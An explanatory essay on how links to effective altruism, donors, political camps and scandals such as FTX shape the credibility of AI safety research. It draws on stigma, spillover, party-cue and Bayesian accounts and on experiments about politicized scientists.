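# How political and fringe associations affect the standing of AI safety research

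## AI safety research and the camps it is associated with

AI safety research is technical and policy work that aims to reduce AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. People in the field test models for dangerous abilities, study their internal workings, look for ways to make them act as their designers intend (the problem of alignment), and draft rules for the companies that build them. The field developed within a few small communities with support from a handful of donors, so outsiders often judge it by its associations as well as its findings. Those associations include the philanthropic movement of effective altruism, politicians on the left and right, AI companies, and some disgraced individuals.

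Philosophers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simplest definition, that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This definition would include work on biased hiring software. They argue that it doesn't match how people in the field talk, since many describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems. The political and personal associations are with AI safety in this narrower sense.

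### Origins

Fear of uncontrollable machines is older than the groups now linked to it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of "the dominance of the machine". The organised field began some forty years later. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is a sharp critique from Transformer, a news site whose main funder is also the field's largest donor. It traces modern alignment work to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded 25 years ago. Many prominent researchers credit his essays and his long Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them in. An online community of self-described rationalists formed around him and met on the forum LessWrong. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the thought experiment of the paperclip maximizer, a machine whose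 only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything else into them. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded an AI safety research centre at Berkeley.

Effective altruism (EA) started from the question of how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces EA's roots to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up more to save lives abroad. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which compares charities by results. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched a pledge to give away at least 10 percent of one's income.

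The argument for moving from malaria nets to AI rests on expected value. If a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, then with eight billion people alive it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and far more if future generations count. Longtermists, who hold that protecting future generations should be a top priority, do count them. People who reject the argument usually object that nobody can estimate such a small probability, or that speculative numbers of future people should not outweigh known suffering now. The rationalists had already concluded that AI was the most likely cause of extinction, and the two movements came to share many members.

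Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that these overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and describe a typical path in which a student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at a tech company and keeps reading the forums. Their study is qualitative, so it explains how a newcomer might absorb the movement's values along with its research questions but does not count how many researchers came in that way.

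### Donors

The largest donor to AI safety research, Open Philanthropy, began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, provides rough funding estimates for these and other sources, many of them best guesses from public information.

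| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Major donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Tallinn |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A large stake in OpenAI |

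The bulletin's figures for 2025 add up to about $550 million, though some money is counted twice because one fund passes it to another. Coefficient Giving supplied a little over 70 percent of that total. Its own count for 2025, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, is somewhat lower, at $351 million for technical safety, security and training programmes. That is up from $168 million in 2024, and more than $1 billion is on track for 2026. One grant, to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is worth $160 million.

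Transformer reports that federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most nonprofits turn to donors who worry about AI risk, and those donors very often have strong ties to effective altruism (EA). A critic can therefore usually link a given research group to the movement in a step or two. Some insiders also suspect that donors skew the research itself. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering what happens inside a model) "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

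If the estimates for 2026 hold, Coefficient Giving's share of the funding will drop to a bit over half. AI safety research would then be less closely tied to one donor, but the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million would tie it more closely to an AI company.

### Spread into universities, companies and government

Universities were slow to take AI safety research seriously. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe", and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their wariness to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Saphra now calls safety a very hot topic among students, and applications to MATS, a training programme for new researchers, have grown roughly twentyfold in three years.

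Companies took up AI safety research earlier. DeepMind, and later OpenAI, offered researchers more computing power and better pay than universities could. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). In late 2023, leading developers and philanthropic partners set up a joint fund of more than $10 million for outside research, and its grantees include university teams (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

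Governments later took up AI safety too. Britain now has an AI Security Institute, and the United States has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose head of safety, Paul Christiano, previously worked at OpenAI and then founded an alignment nonprofit. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) trace the same shift in Europe in *AI going rogue?*. A public warning by the Center for AI Safety about the "risk of extinction from AI" appeared in a speech to the EU parliament, and a year later the European Commission made Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent voice on AI risk, chair of a working group on its Code of Practice.

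The field reached these institutions without all the usual marks of an academic discipline. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety when they compared safety papers with ethics papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, so they had to extend an earlier collection with papers from 35 laboratories and from individual authors. Much of the newest work appears first as preprints or as posts on LessWrong. A policymaker who cannot assess a technical result would normally rely on the reputation of the journal or university behind it. When a result has neither, the funder's name is one of the few remaining ways to judge it.

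### Who effective altruists are, and who is not one

EA leans left. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite the movement's 2024 survey, in which 70 percent of respondents leaned left, 68.8 percent were men and 75 percent were white, with an average age of 32.4. The survey's own results show that 4.5 percent placed themselves on the right. The roughly 2,000 respondents were volunteers, and nobody knows the movement's true make-up, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the large gap between left and right.

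These figures cover effective altruists, and many AI safety researchers do not identify with EA. The two groups are hard to separate. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions from September 2026, puts the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo in a separate camp of "safetyists". It describes effective altruists as mostly funding the work and safetyists as doing it, but many people in EA also do the research. The guide includes Yudkowsky in EA, whereas AFP's explainer treats his rationalists as a separate but related movement. Anthropic is also hard to classify. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is not part of EA, and Scribner reports that neither he nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. But Karnofsky, who is Daniela Amodei's husband, works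 at Anthropic, and many of the firm's early staff and funders had close EA ties. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say it is an oversimplification that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism.

### The camps

Effective altruists would say, roughly, that advanced AI could do enormous good but has a real chance of going catastrophically wrong, and that because few people were working on that risk, money and careers devoted to it do more good than they would elsewhere. Many took jobs at AI companies for this reason, believing in both the benefits and the danger.

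Effective accelerationists (e/acc) hold that delaying AI causes deaths. They think faster AI would bring earlier medical advances, higher living standards and less dangerous work, so anyone who wants to slow it down must justify doing so. The tech right agrees, and also argues that domestic regulation would let China take the lead. Texas Public Radio names the investor Marc Andreessen and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks as the tech right's leading figures.

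The populist right distrusts the companies that the tech right champions. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson talk about lost jobs, child safety, threats to religious and social values, and the political power of technology firms. Bannon wants to slow development, create a national regulator, and cut China off from American AI. Both wings belong to Trump's coalition, so the right has no single position on AI risk.

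On the left, the critics most often at odds with AI safety researchers come from AI ethics. They start from harms that are already documented: biased facial recognition and hiring software, exploited workers, mass surveillance, the environmental cost of data centres, and the concentration of power in a few firms. Some of them argue that talk of a future superintelligence distracts from these harms and lets companies escape responsibility. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the faults of language models, goes further. In a paper introduced by DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, she and Émile Torres argue that the ideals behind the race to build human-level AI descend from eugenics, and they place rationalism, EA and longtermism in that lineage. Others on the left take a different view, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants an immediate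 pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own field. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and reports that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. This is evidence of separation, but not necessarily of hostility, since researchers in any two specialisms mostly write with their own colleagues. The fields overlap more in subject matter than in authorship. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, working from 3,550 papers, found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

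A smaller group regards AI as a "normal technology", powerful but neither salvation nor doom.

AI companies fall into different camps. Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI say that powerful AI is coming regardless of who builds it, that the dangers are serious, and that careful developers should therefore lead its development. Critics call this safety-washing, or using the danger as advertising. By September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other chief executives were asking for a slower pace, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued against any slowdown. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped found a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour regulation.

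### Terms, and three reactions that people run together

A field can lose attention, money, staff or influence because of who is linked to it rather than what it found. For AI safety research, the links to EA also brought in most of its money, and a fair account would weigh that against the losses.

AI safety researchers can lose standing through spillover, in which the bad reputation of one person or group spreads to others in the same category. After the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, a researcher who had never met him could still lose standing by sharing a label with him. Politics can also damage researchers' standing. A party cue is a signal that a party or its leaders support or oppose something, which people use instead of judging it themselves. If enough cues point the same way, the result may be partisan coding, in which a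 position is widely taken to belong to one party. A single hostile speech is a cue, but it does not prove that partisan coding has happened.

Not every hostile reaction is an association cost, and people tend to lump three different reactions together. The plainest is rejecting a claim because of its source. "Americanism, not effective altruism", a Defense Department post from September 2026, fits this description because it contains no statement about whether AI is dangerous.

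Discounting a source for a known bias is often reasonable. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers questioned how AI Impacts had framed the existential risk questions in its survey of AI experts, because the group had received money from effective altruist funders. Other researchers can check such a suspicion by reading the questions or repeating the survey.

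A made-up example shows how discounting a source for bias differs from rejecting it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous. An impartial tester would report danger 80 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it were safe. Because a report of danger is four times as likely if the model is dangerous, it should raise the listener's estimate to 50 percent. A tester inclined to alarm might report danger 90 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 60 percent if it were safe. The same report should then raise the estimate only to about 27 percent. A listener who rejects the source outright stays at 20 percent whatever the tester reports.

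Disagreeing with a claim is different from rejecting it because of who is associated with it. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen argued that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed and that fears of existential risk are overblown. He may be wrong, but he would dispute the same claims if they came from a stranger.

One speaker often does all three at once. Scribner reports that Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations. In doing so, Sacks points to real funding ties, makes a contestable argument that stricter rules would handicap the United States, and uses a name that encourages listeners to dismiss the whole field. The harm from association is only the part of his effect that would disappear if the same findings came from an unconnected source.

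## Why association can cost a field its hearing

Sociologists, political scientists and management scholars have each described how people's connections change the way others treat what they say, though few had AI in mind. Their accounts differ on who reacts to a bad association and how far the damage spreads, so a listener's reasons for turning away from AI safety research affect what, if anything, would win them back.

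### Stigma by connection

In *Stigma and Social Identity* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "courtesy stigma" for the discredit that falls on people who have done nothing discreditable themselves but are close to someone in disgrace. The loyal spouse of a mental patient and a hangman's family both take on some of this discredit, because the wider society treats them and the disgraced person in some respects as one. He cites a letter to a newspaper advice column from a twelve-year-old girl whose schoolmates avoided her because her father had been in prison. Their mothers thought her company would hurt the children's reputations.

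Goffman thought stigma spreads in waves of "diminishing intensity", so a person with a courtesy stigma can pass only a little of it on to friends. He added that this spread gives people a reason to avoid or end relationships with stigmatized people.

If AI safety research lost standing by association after FTX collapsed, organisations that took Bankman-Fried's money should have lost the most. Those that only shared staff or a donor with them should have lost less, and a university group linked to them only by its subject should have lost almost nothing. Researchers who can find money elsewhere would also be likely to cut ties first, making those who remain look more like a clique.

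Goffman suggested a rough way to judge a stigma's strength by how eminent a member of the category can become without having to act as its representative. The effective altruist label seems fairly persistent by this measure. Journalists covering Anthropic still discuss whether Dario Amodei belongs to the movement, although he says he does not. But Goffman worked from memoirs, interviews and letters, which show that courtesy stigma exists but not how large it is. His cases, such as blindness and a prison record, are also much harder to shed than a grant from an unpopular donor.

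### Spillover between strangers

Unlike courtesy stigma, which requires a relationship, spillover can occur between groups that share only a label. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured spillover in the American chemical industry. It argues that outsiders judge each firm partly by what the others do because they cannot see how carefully each firm handles its risks.

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King excluded that disaster and studied 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations strayed from their expected values over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share price. In the five years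 after Bhopal, it cost them about 1.1 percent, roughly the average loss from 1980 to 2000 for the firms that had the accidents. Then the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a voluntary code that involved plant tours and more openness with local officials, and other firms' losses became negligible.

After the code was adopted, other firms lost less when a member had an accident, and this held equally for members and non-members. Barnett and King think openness explains the change, since people learn little from an accident at a plant they already understand. Earlier studies had found that members cut their pollution no faster than other firms, so the code seems to have repaired the industry's reputation without clearly improving its conduct. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that something else calmed investors around 1990, though Barnett and King tested whether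 fading memories of Bhopal explained the pattern and found no support for that.

AI safety research has no share price, but by the same logic, a large scandal should make later and smaller ones more damaging. An embarrassing story about a rationalist group would then do more harm after FTX than before it. An organisation that opens its funding and methods to inspection would also protect other organisations from the effects of its own mistakes, but would gain no protection from theirs. Each organisation therefore has less reason to be open than would be best for the field as a whole.

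### Party cues

The political scientist John Zaller built the best-known account of how party cues shape opinion in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, reproduces its four axioms:

- The more a person engages with an issue, the more messages about it they receive and understand.
- People resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash.
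- Considerations that people have met recently come to mind most easily.
- People answer survey questions by averaging whatever comes to mind.

Suppose a Republican senator calls AI safety a left-wing project. A conservative who follows politics closely hears the remark, recognises the senator as an ally and resists the next warning from a safety researcher. A conservative who pays little attention to politics probably never hears the remark. She may well accept a warning about AI that she hears on the radio, because she does not know that it is associated with the other side. The gap between the parties should therefore appear first, and be widest, among people who follow politics most closely.

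Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, reported this pattern in a 2008 survey of registered voters, on issues from taxes and Iraq to handguns. His most telling example is the federal deficit. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it an important problem under George W. Bush, and Republicans were more likely to do so under Barack Obama. Both times, the difference was largest among the well informed. People reasoning independently about deficits would have been unlikely to switch positions in this way.

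In the same essay, Zaller takes back parts of his original theory. He had thought party positions came from science-minded experts, but he came to think that interest groups and activists matter more. On abortion, feminists and religious conservatives fought their way into the coalitions that choose each party's candidates, and the parties' positions followed. Some voters who cared strongly about abortion then switched parties rather than change their minds. Zaller also accepted evidence that partisans will repeat the party line in a survey but give it little weight when they vote.

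Agreement among AI experts would not by itself keep the two parties from dividing over AI risk. Much would depend on which activists gain influence in each coalition. The tech right and the populist right currently send Republican voters opposite cues, and on Zaller's account, public opinion should not divide much along party lines until one of them prevails. Even if polls then showed a partisan gap, the issue might not change many votes.

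### Risks that become badges

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people perceive risk, puts more weight on ordinary social groups and less on party leaders. Nobody can verify most of the science they depend on, so people become good at working out who knows what, and they do it best among others like themselves. Kahan (2015) points out in *What is the “science of science communication”?* that about half of Americans wrongly believe antibiotics kill viruses, yet they still know to see a doctor when they are ill and to take what she prescribes.

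People normally come to agree on what scientists know, but this fails when a position on a factual question becomes a sign of loyalty to a group. Kahan (2010) wrote in *Fixing the Communications Failures* that people then endorse whichever position strengthens their ties to those who share their commitments. His research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2013), imagined a parent whose doctor recommends a vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. When she tells a friend, the friend replies that she needs a new doctor. Kahan and Landrum (2017) compare the hostile meanings that attach to such positions to pollution, because they spoil the conditions that normally allow people to agree.

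Kahan found that on climate change, the members of opposing groups who understand science best are the furthest apart. A campaign to teach the public more about AI could therefore widen an existing division. More hopefully for AI, he also found that most risks, including those from medical x-rays, artificial sweeteners and power lines, never divide people. He says such issues outnumber the polarising ones by orders of magnitude.

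AI risk probably starts from a worse position than x-rays did, because words like "doomer" and "accelerationist" already label people by their attitude to it. But mainly people who follow the AI industry use these words. On Kahan's account, the danger comes when a churchgoer in Ohio or a union member in Michigan learns that people like them do not worry about AI, or that people like them must worry about it.

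### How scientists guard their borders

Researchers in neighbouring disciplines have their own reasons to distance themselves from AI safety. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) examines how scientists distinguish science from non-science in practice. In what Gieryn calls boundary-work, scientists define a rival activity as non-science by attributing to science selected qualities that the rival lacks. This helps them win authority and jobs, deny both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and keep politicians from interfering in their research.

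One of Gieryn's cases is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when British scientists had few posts and poor facilities. The government still had the Church of England call national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera. Tyndall encouraged a test in which the nation would pray for one hospital to see whether its death rate fell. Nobody ran it, but the proposal set off a furious argument, in which scientists wanted some of the clergy's prestige. Tyndall also had to compete with engineers, because many Britons believed that steam engines and telegraphs owed little to scientific research. Gieryn concluded that scientists can describe science as theoretical or empirical, pure or applied, depending on which best sets it apart from a particular rival.

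Machine-learning professors compete with AI safety researchers for students, grants and the authority to tell governments what AI will do, whereas astronomers lose nothing if AI safety is accepted as a science. Hostility should therefore be strongest in neighbouring disciplines, and it should soften once safety work brings them money and students. Academics have recently warmed to the field, which fits this explanation, although better research would have had the same effect. AI safety researchers have a similar incentive to exclude their own fringe.

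Shutting people out can also be correct. Another of Gieryn's cases is the dispute over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. The critics who wanted phrenologists kept out of science were right that the shape of a person's skull does not reveal their character.

### When discounting a source is rational

The two testers in the earlier example differed in their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely someone is to make a claim if it is true than if it is false. The ratio was 4 for the impartial tester and 1.5 for the one inclined to alarm. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, a listener should multiply the prior odds by this ratio.

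If a listener gives a claim about AI a 30 percent chance of being true, the odds are 3 to 7. Support from an independent expert with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 12 to 7, or 63 percent. Support from one with a ratio of 1.5 raises them to only 4.5 to 7, or 39 percent.

| Who makes the claim | Combined ratio | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One independent expert at 4 | 4 | 63% |
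| One independent expert at 1.5 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Ten independent experts at 1.5 | about 58 | 96% |
| Ten experts who form three independent clusters, each at 1.5 | about 3.4 | 59% |
| Ten experts who repeat one network's view, at 1.5 | 1.5 | 39% |

Agreement among ten mildly biased experts is overwhelming evidence if they reached their views separately, but it is worth no more than one expert's opinion if they are repeating one another. The number of separate judgements therefore matters more than whether each researcher leans towards alarm, and critics who describe AI safety groups as a single coordinated network are in effect arguing that the groups' agreement should count as one opinion. The close overlap of forums, reading groups and donors gives a listener some reason to count fewer separate judgements than there are researchers, but counting only one would be a mistake, since people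 who share a donor can still disagree. Goffman warned against this mistake when he noted that outsiders call a category of people a "group" even when its members have no capacity to act together.

The same arithmetic applies to reassurances. Suppose the tester inclined to alarm reports that a model is safe. She would do that 10 percent of the time if it were dangerous and 40 percent of the time if it were safe, so her report should lower the listener's estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 30 percent to about 10. An impartial tester's report of safety would have the same effect. A listener who discounts a group's warnings for bias and also ignores its reassurances is not following the rule.

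The theorem doesn't supply the ratios, though. A person who dislikes effective altruists can assign every one of them a ratio of 1, so that their word counts for nothing, and still apply the theorem correctly. Bullock (2007), in a dissertation on how partisans revise their beliefs, judged the theorem so accommodating that it falls far short of an ideal standard of rationality. Discounting someone's word needs its own evidence, such as a record of failed predictions or of disagreements that a donor punished.

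All of this concerns testimony, where the listener has only someone's word to go on. If a safety group publishes its test questions and code, and an independent laboratory runs them and gets the same result, the listener can rely on the laboratory and the design of the test. Who devised the test no longer matters much, and refusing to look at the result because of who paid for the original work would mean ignoring good evidence.

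Checking results has limits. A group that runs a hundred tests and publishes the ten most alarming can mislead people even if all ten hold up, so an outsider should ask about the other ninety. Few outsiders have the computing power or access to repeat work on the largest models. Nobody can directly test the field's central claim, that future systems might cause a catastrophe. Experiments on present models are relevant evidence, but forecasting from them takes judgement, and there the reputation of the people judging matters.

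### Radical flanks

A movement's most extreme members can help its moderates. If a legislator who dislikes regulation hears only from people who want mandatory safety tests for large models, theirs is the most drastic proposal she has to consider. If other campaigners then ask her for a permanent ban on superintelligence, as Senator Sanders does, mandatory testing becomes a middle option, and passing it lets her respond to public worry without granting the ban.

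The same campaigners can hurt the moderates if the legislator cannot tell the two groups apart, or if an opponent convinces her voters that testing is the first step to a ban. The ban's unpopularity then spreads to the moderates, which is an example of spillover within a movement.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on how clearly the audience can tell moderates from radicals. Moderates can make the difference clearer by criticising the radicals in public, but they lose allies by doing so. This is awkward in AI safety because the two sides often share a premise. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent and asks for voluntary testing can sound less consistent than one who gives the same number and asks for a ban.

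Moderates can benefit from an extreme demand if it shifts what counts as the middle. They have much less to gain from extreme conduct, such as violence or fraud, because it introduces no new proposal. The effects can also differ by audience. A loud call for a ban might make a testing bill easier to pass while making a cautious university less willing to host a safety centre. If a study finds no effect on average, the reason may be that two large effects cancelled out.

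### Why private sympathisers stay away

A funder or an official can take AI risk seriously and still avoid the people who work on it, because anyone who backs them shares the benefits with others but takes the blame alone.

Suppose an official could fund a safety project worth 100 units to her country. Her agency would receive perhaps 1 unit of that, in credit. There is a 1 in 20 chance that the grantee is later caught up in a scandal, which would do the agency 40 units of harm through hearings and bad press. The agency's expected loss is 2 and its expected gain is 1, so she declines the project, even though she believes in it and the country would be much better off with it. This is the reverse of the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze because each keeps the gain from an extra animal but shares the damage to the pasture. Officials in this position underfund because their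 agency bears the harm from a scandal but receives little of the project's benefit.

The incentive is stronger because nobody reports on the grants an agency did not make, and an employer who turns away a good candidate with links to LessWrong never finds out what she lost. According to a broker quoted by Barnett and King, the Bhopal disaster gave insurers "an excuse to say no", and they used it even against chemical operations that posed no hazard to the public.

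Politicians will do the same over much larger matters. In 1963 John F. Kennedy told a friendly journalist that the United States had no chance of staying in Vietnam, but that he could not give it up to the communists and then win re-election. Zaller notes that polls at the time showed no deep commitment to Vietnam among voters. Kennedy was acting on a guess about what they would think once Republicans had attacked him for losing Vietnam. An official today might likewise avoid AI safety groups for fear of an attack that nobody has yet made.

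This caution reinforces itself. Each wary funder who stays out leaves the field more dependent on donors who do not mind the association, and a field that relies on one large donor looks more like a faction to the next funder. Funders who enter together each take less of the blame, which is an advantage of the joint fund of AI developers and philanthropists, whether or not its founders intended it. This whole account is hard to verify because avoidance leaves little evidence, and outsiders cannot distinguish an official who fears the association from one who honestly thinks the risk from AI is overblown.

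### Telling the mechanisms apart

More than one of these mechanisms can affect the same person. A finding only that trust in AI safety researchers fell after a scandal would fit nearly all of them, so distinguishing them requires more detailed evidence.

| Mechanism | What the data should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy stigma | Losses shrink with each step away from the disgraced person | Groups with no ties lose as much as direct grantees |
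| Category spillover | Everyone under the label loses, and by more after a major scandal | Losses follow personal and financial ties only |
| Party cues | The gap opens first among people who follow politics, and reverses if party leaders do | The inattentive divide just as much |
| Group meaning | People who understand science best are furthest apart | They converge across groups |
| Boundary-work | Hostility peaks in neighbouring disciplines and rises with competition for money and posts | Distant disciplines are equally hostile |
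| Rational discounting | The discount disappears once unconnected researchers repeat a result | It survives replication |
| Fear of blame | Anonymous support exceeds public support, and the difference narrows when others join in | Private and public answers match |

Party cues and group meaning are the hardest pair to tell apart, because Zaller and Kahan both expect well-informed people to divide the most. A sudden reversal by a party's leaders would help distinguish them. If opinion follows within months, the leaders were shaping it, but if people keep the old view because their friends still hold it, its meaning to the group no longer depended on the party.

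An experiment could, at least in principle, separate prejudice from sensible discounting. Researchers could show people the same safety result under the name of either an EA-linked funder or an unconnected one, then tell both groups that outside researchers had replicated it. Sensible discounters should then believe the result about equally under either name. Any remaining difference would reflect prejudice about the funder.

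## Experiments on how a messenger's politics and scandals affect trust

Nobody appears to have published the most useful experiment on this question, which would show people the same AI safety finding under either an EA-linked name or a neutral one. No published experiment seems to have randomised which party endorsed a warning about AI risk, or whether the person giving the warning had ties to someone in disgrace. The best available estimates come from medicine, climate science and protest movements, where researchers have randomised a messenger's politics and found effects ranging from nothing to a collapse in trust.

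### When a journal backs a candidate

The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how news of the endorsement changed people's trust. In the summer of 2021 he recruited 4,260 American adults online. A random half saw a summary and screenshot of the editorial, which criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. The rest read about the journal's new visual design. Everyone then rated how well informed and how unbiased they thought *Nature* was, and did the same for American scientists in general.

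The table shows how reading about the endorsement affected the 3,885 participants who preferred either Biden or Trump. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. If answers followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.85 would move someone from the middle to about the 20th percentile, and a fall of 0.13 only to about the 45th.

| Statement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
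|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| American scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| American scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Human-caused climate change is real | −0.02 | +0.01 |

Only the first gain among Biden supporters was statistically significant, while all the losses among Trump supporters were significant except the one on climate change. The endorsement did not measurably change views of which candidate would handle the pandemic better.

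Zhang also offered participants a choice of articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites. At the time, the Delta variant was spreading and Americans were searching for information about it in record numbers. In the control group, 37.1 percent of Trump supporters asked for the *Nature* article. Reading about the endorsement cut that by 14.2 percentage points, or more than a third, so Trump supporters' answers to the trust questions were not just a show of partisan loyalty.

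The losses for scientists in general were 15 to 25 percent as large as those for *Nature*, which fits Goffman's idea that stigma weakens as it spreads. The losses for scientists are also the least certain part of the result. In *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19"*, Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) recomputed Zhang's figures and tried other methods of analysis. They confirmed the damage to the journal but found weaker evidence of damage to scientists as a whole.

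Before showing either message, Zhang asked participants how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. This is the pattern to expect if people were responding to new information. A reminder that *Nature* was political would have affected both groups alike. Some of the reaction therefore looks like sensible discounting for bias, though participants may have discounted too much. The result also suggests that an association reduces trust most when people first learn of it, so a congressional aide who has known for years that effective altruists fund AI safety research may barely react to another article about it.

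Zhang did not follow up to see whether the distrust lasted. He also warns that the spillover may depend on the fame of *Nature*, because people can see the journal as representing science itself. Few AI safety organisations are famous enough to represent their field this way, but the effective altruism movement might be.

### Scientists who post about politics

Most scientists who take sides in politics do so under their own names. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) examined the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022. They found that 44 percent had taken a position on at least one of five divisive topics, such as abortion or immigration, compared with 7 percent of other American users.

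To measure how much this reduces a scientist's credibility, they showed 1,704 Americans profiles of invented scientists. Each profile gave the scientist's gender, field, rank and university, plus a Twitter bio and a real tweet that signalled political views. Respondents rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10. Neutral scientists were rated most credible, and the table shows how much lower the others scored.

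| Scientist's apparent politics | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same as neutral | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same as neutral | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

Respondents' willingness to read an opinion piece by the scientist followed the same pattern. Alabrese and her colleagues replicated the main results with 2,000 new respondents. The updated paper, *Politicized scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2025), reports these results for 4,000 Americans.

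The strong Republican's large average penalty comes mostly from Democratic respondents. The tweets may also have contributed, because each political profile had its own bio and post, and a respondent who gave the strong Republican a low score may have objected to the post rather than the party. Surveys show that effective altruists lean left, so the rows for Democratic scientists are probably the closest comparison for AI safety. They suggest a modest loss overall and a larger one among Republicans.

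A scientist can lose credibility without mentioning a party. In a further task, the researchers used only profiles of economists and compared the effects of sharing politically charged research with those of openly signalling an affiliation. Republicans gave less credit to economists who only shared research that clashed with Republican views, and less still if the economist also leaned left. This may matter more for AI safety than the results on party affiliation. Researchers can keep their politics private, but if people came to see AI risk as a Democratic concern, a safety researcher would lose credibility with Republicans just for describing her work.

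Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 135 journalists, who reacted much as the public did. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33 percent less credible than neutral ones and were 40 percent less likely to pick their opinion pieces for a newsletter. For Democratic scientists, the reductions were 5 and 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Many of the journalists were liberal, and the conservative ones showed a comparable bias in the opposite direction.

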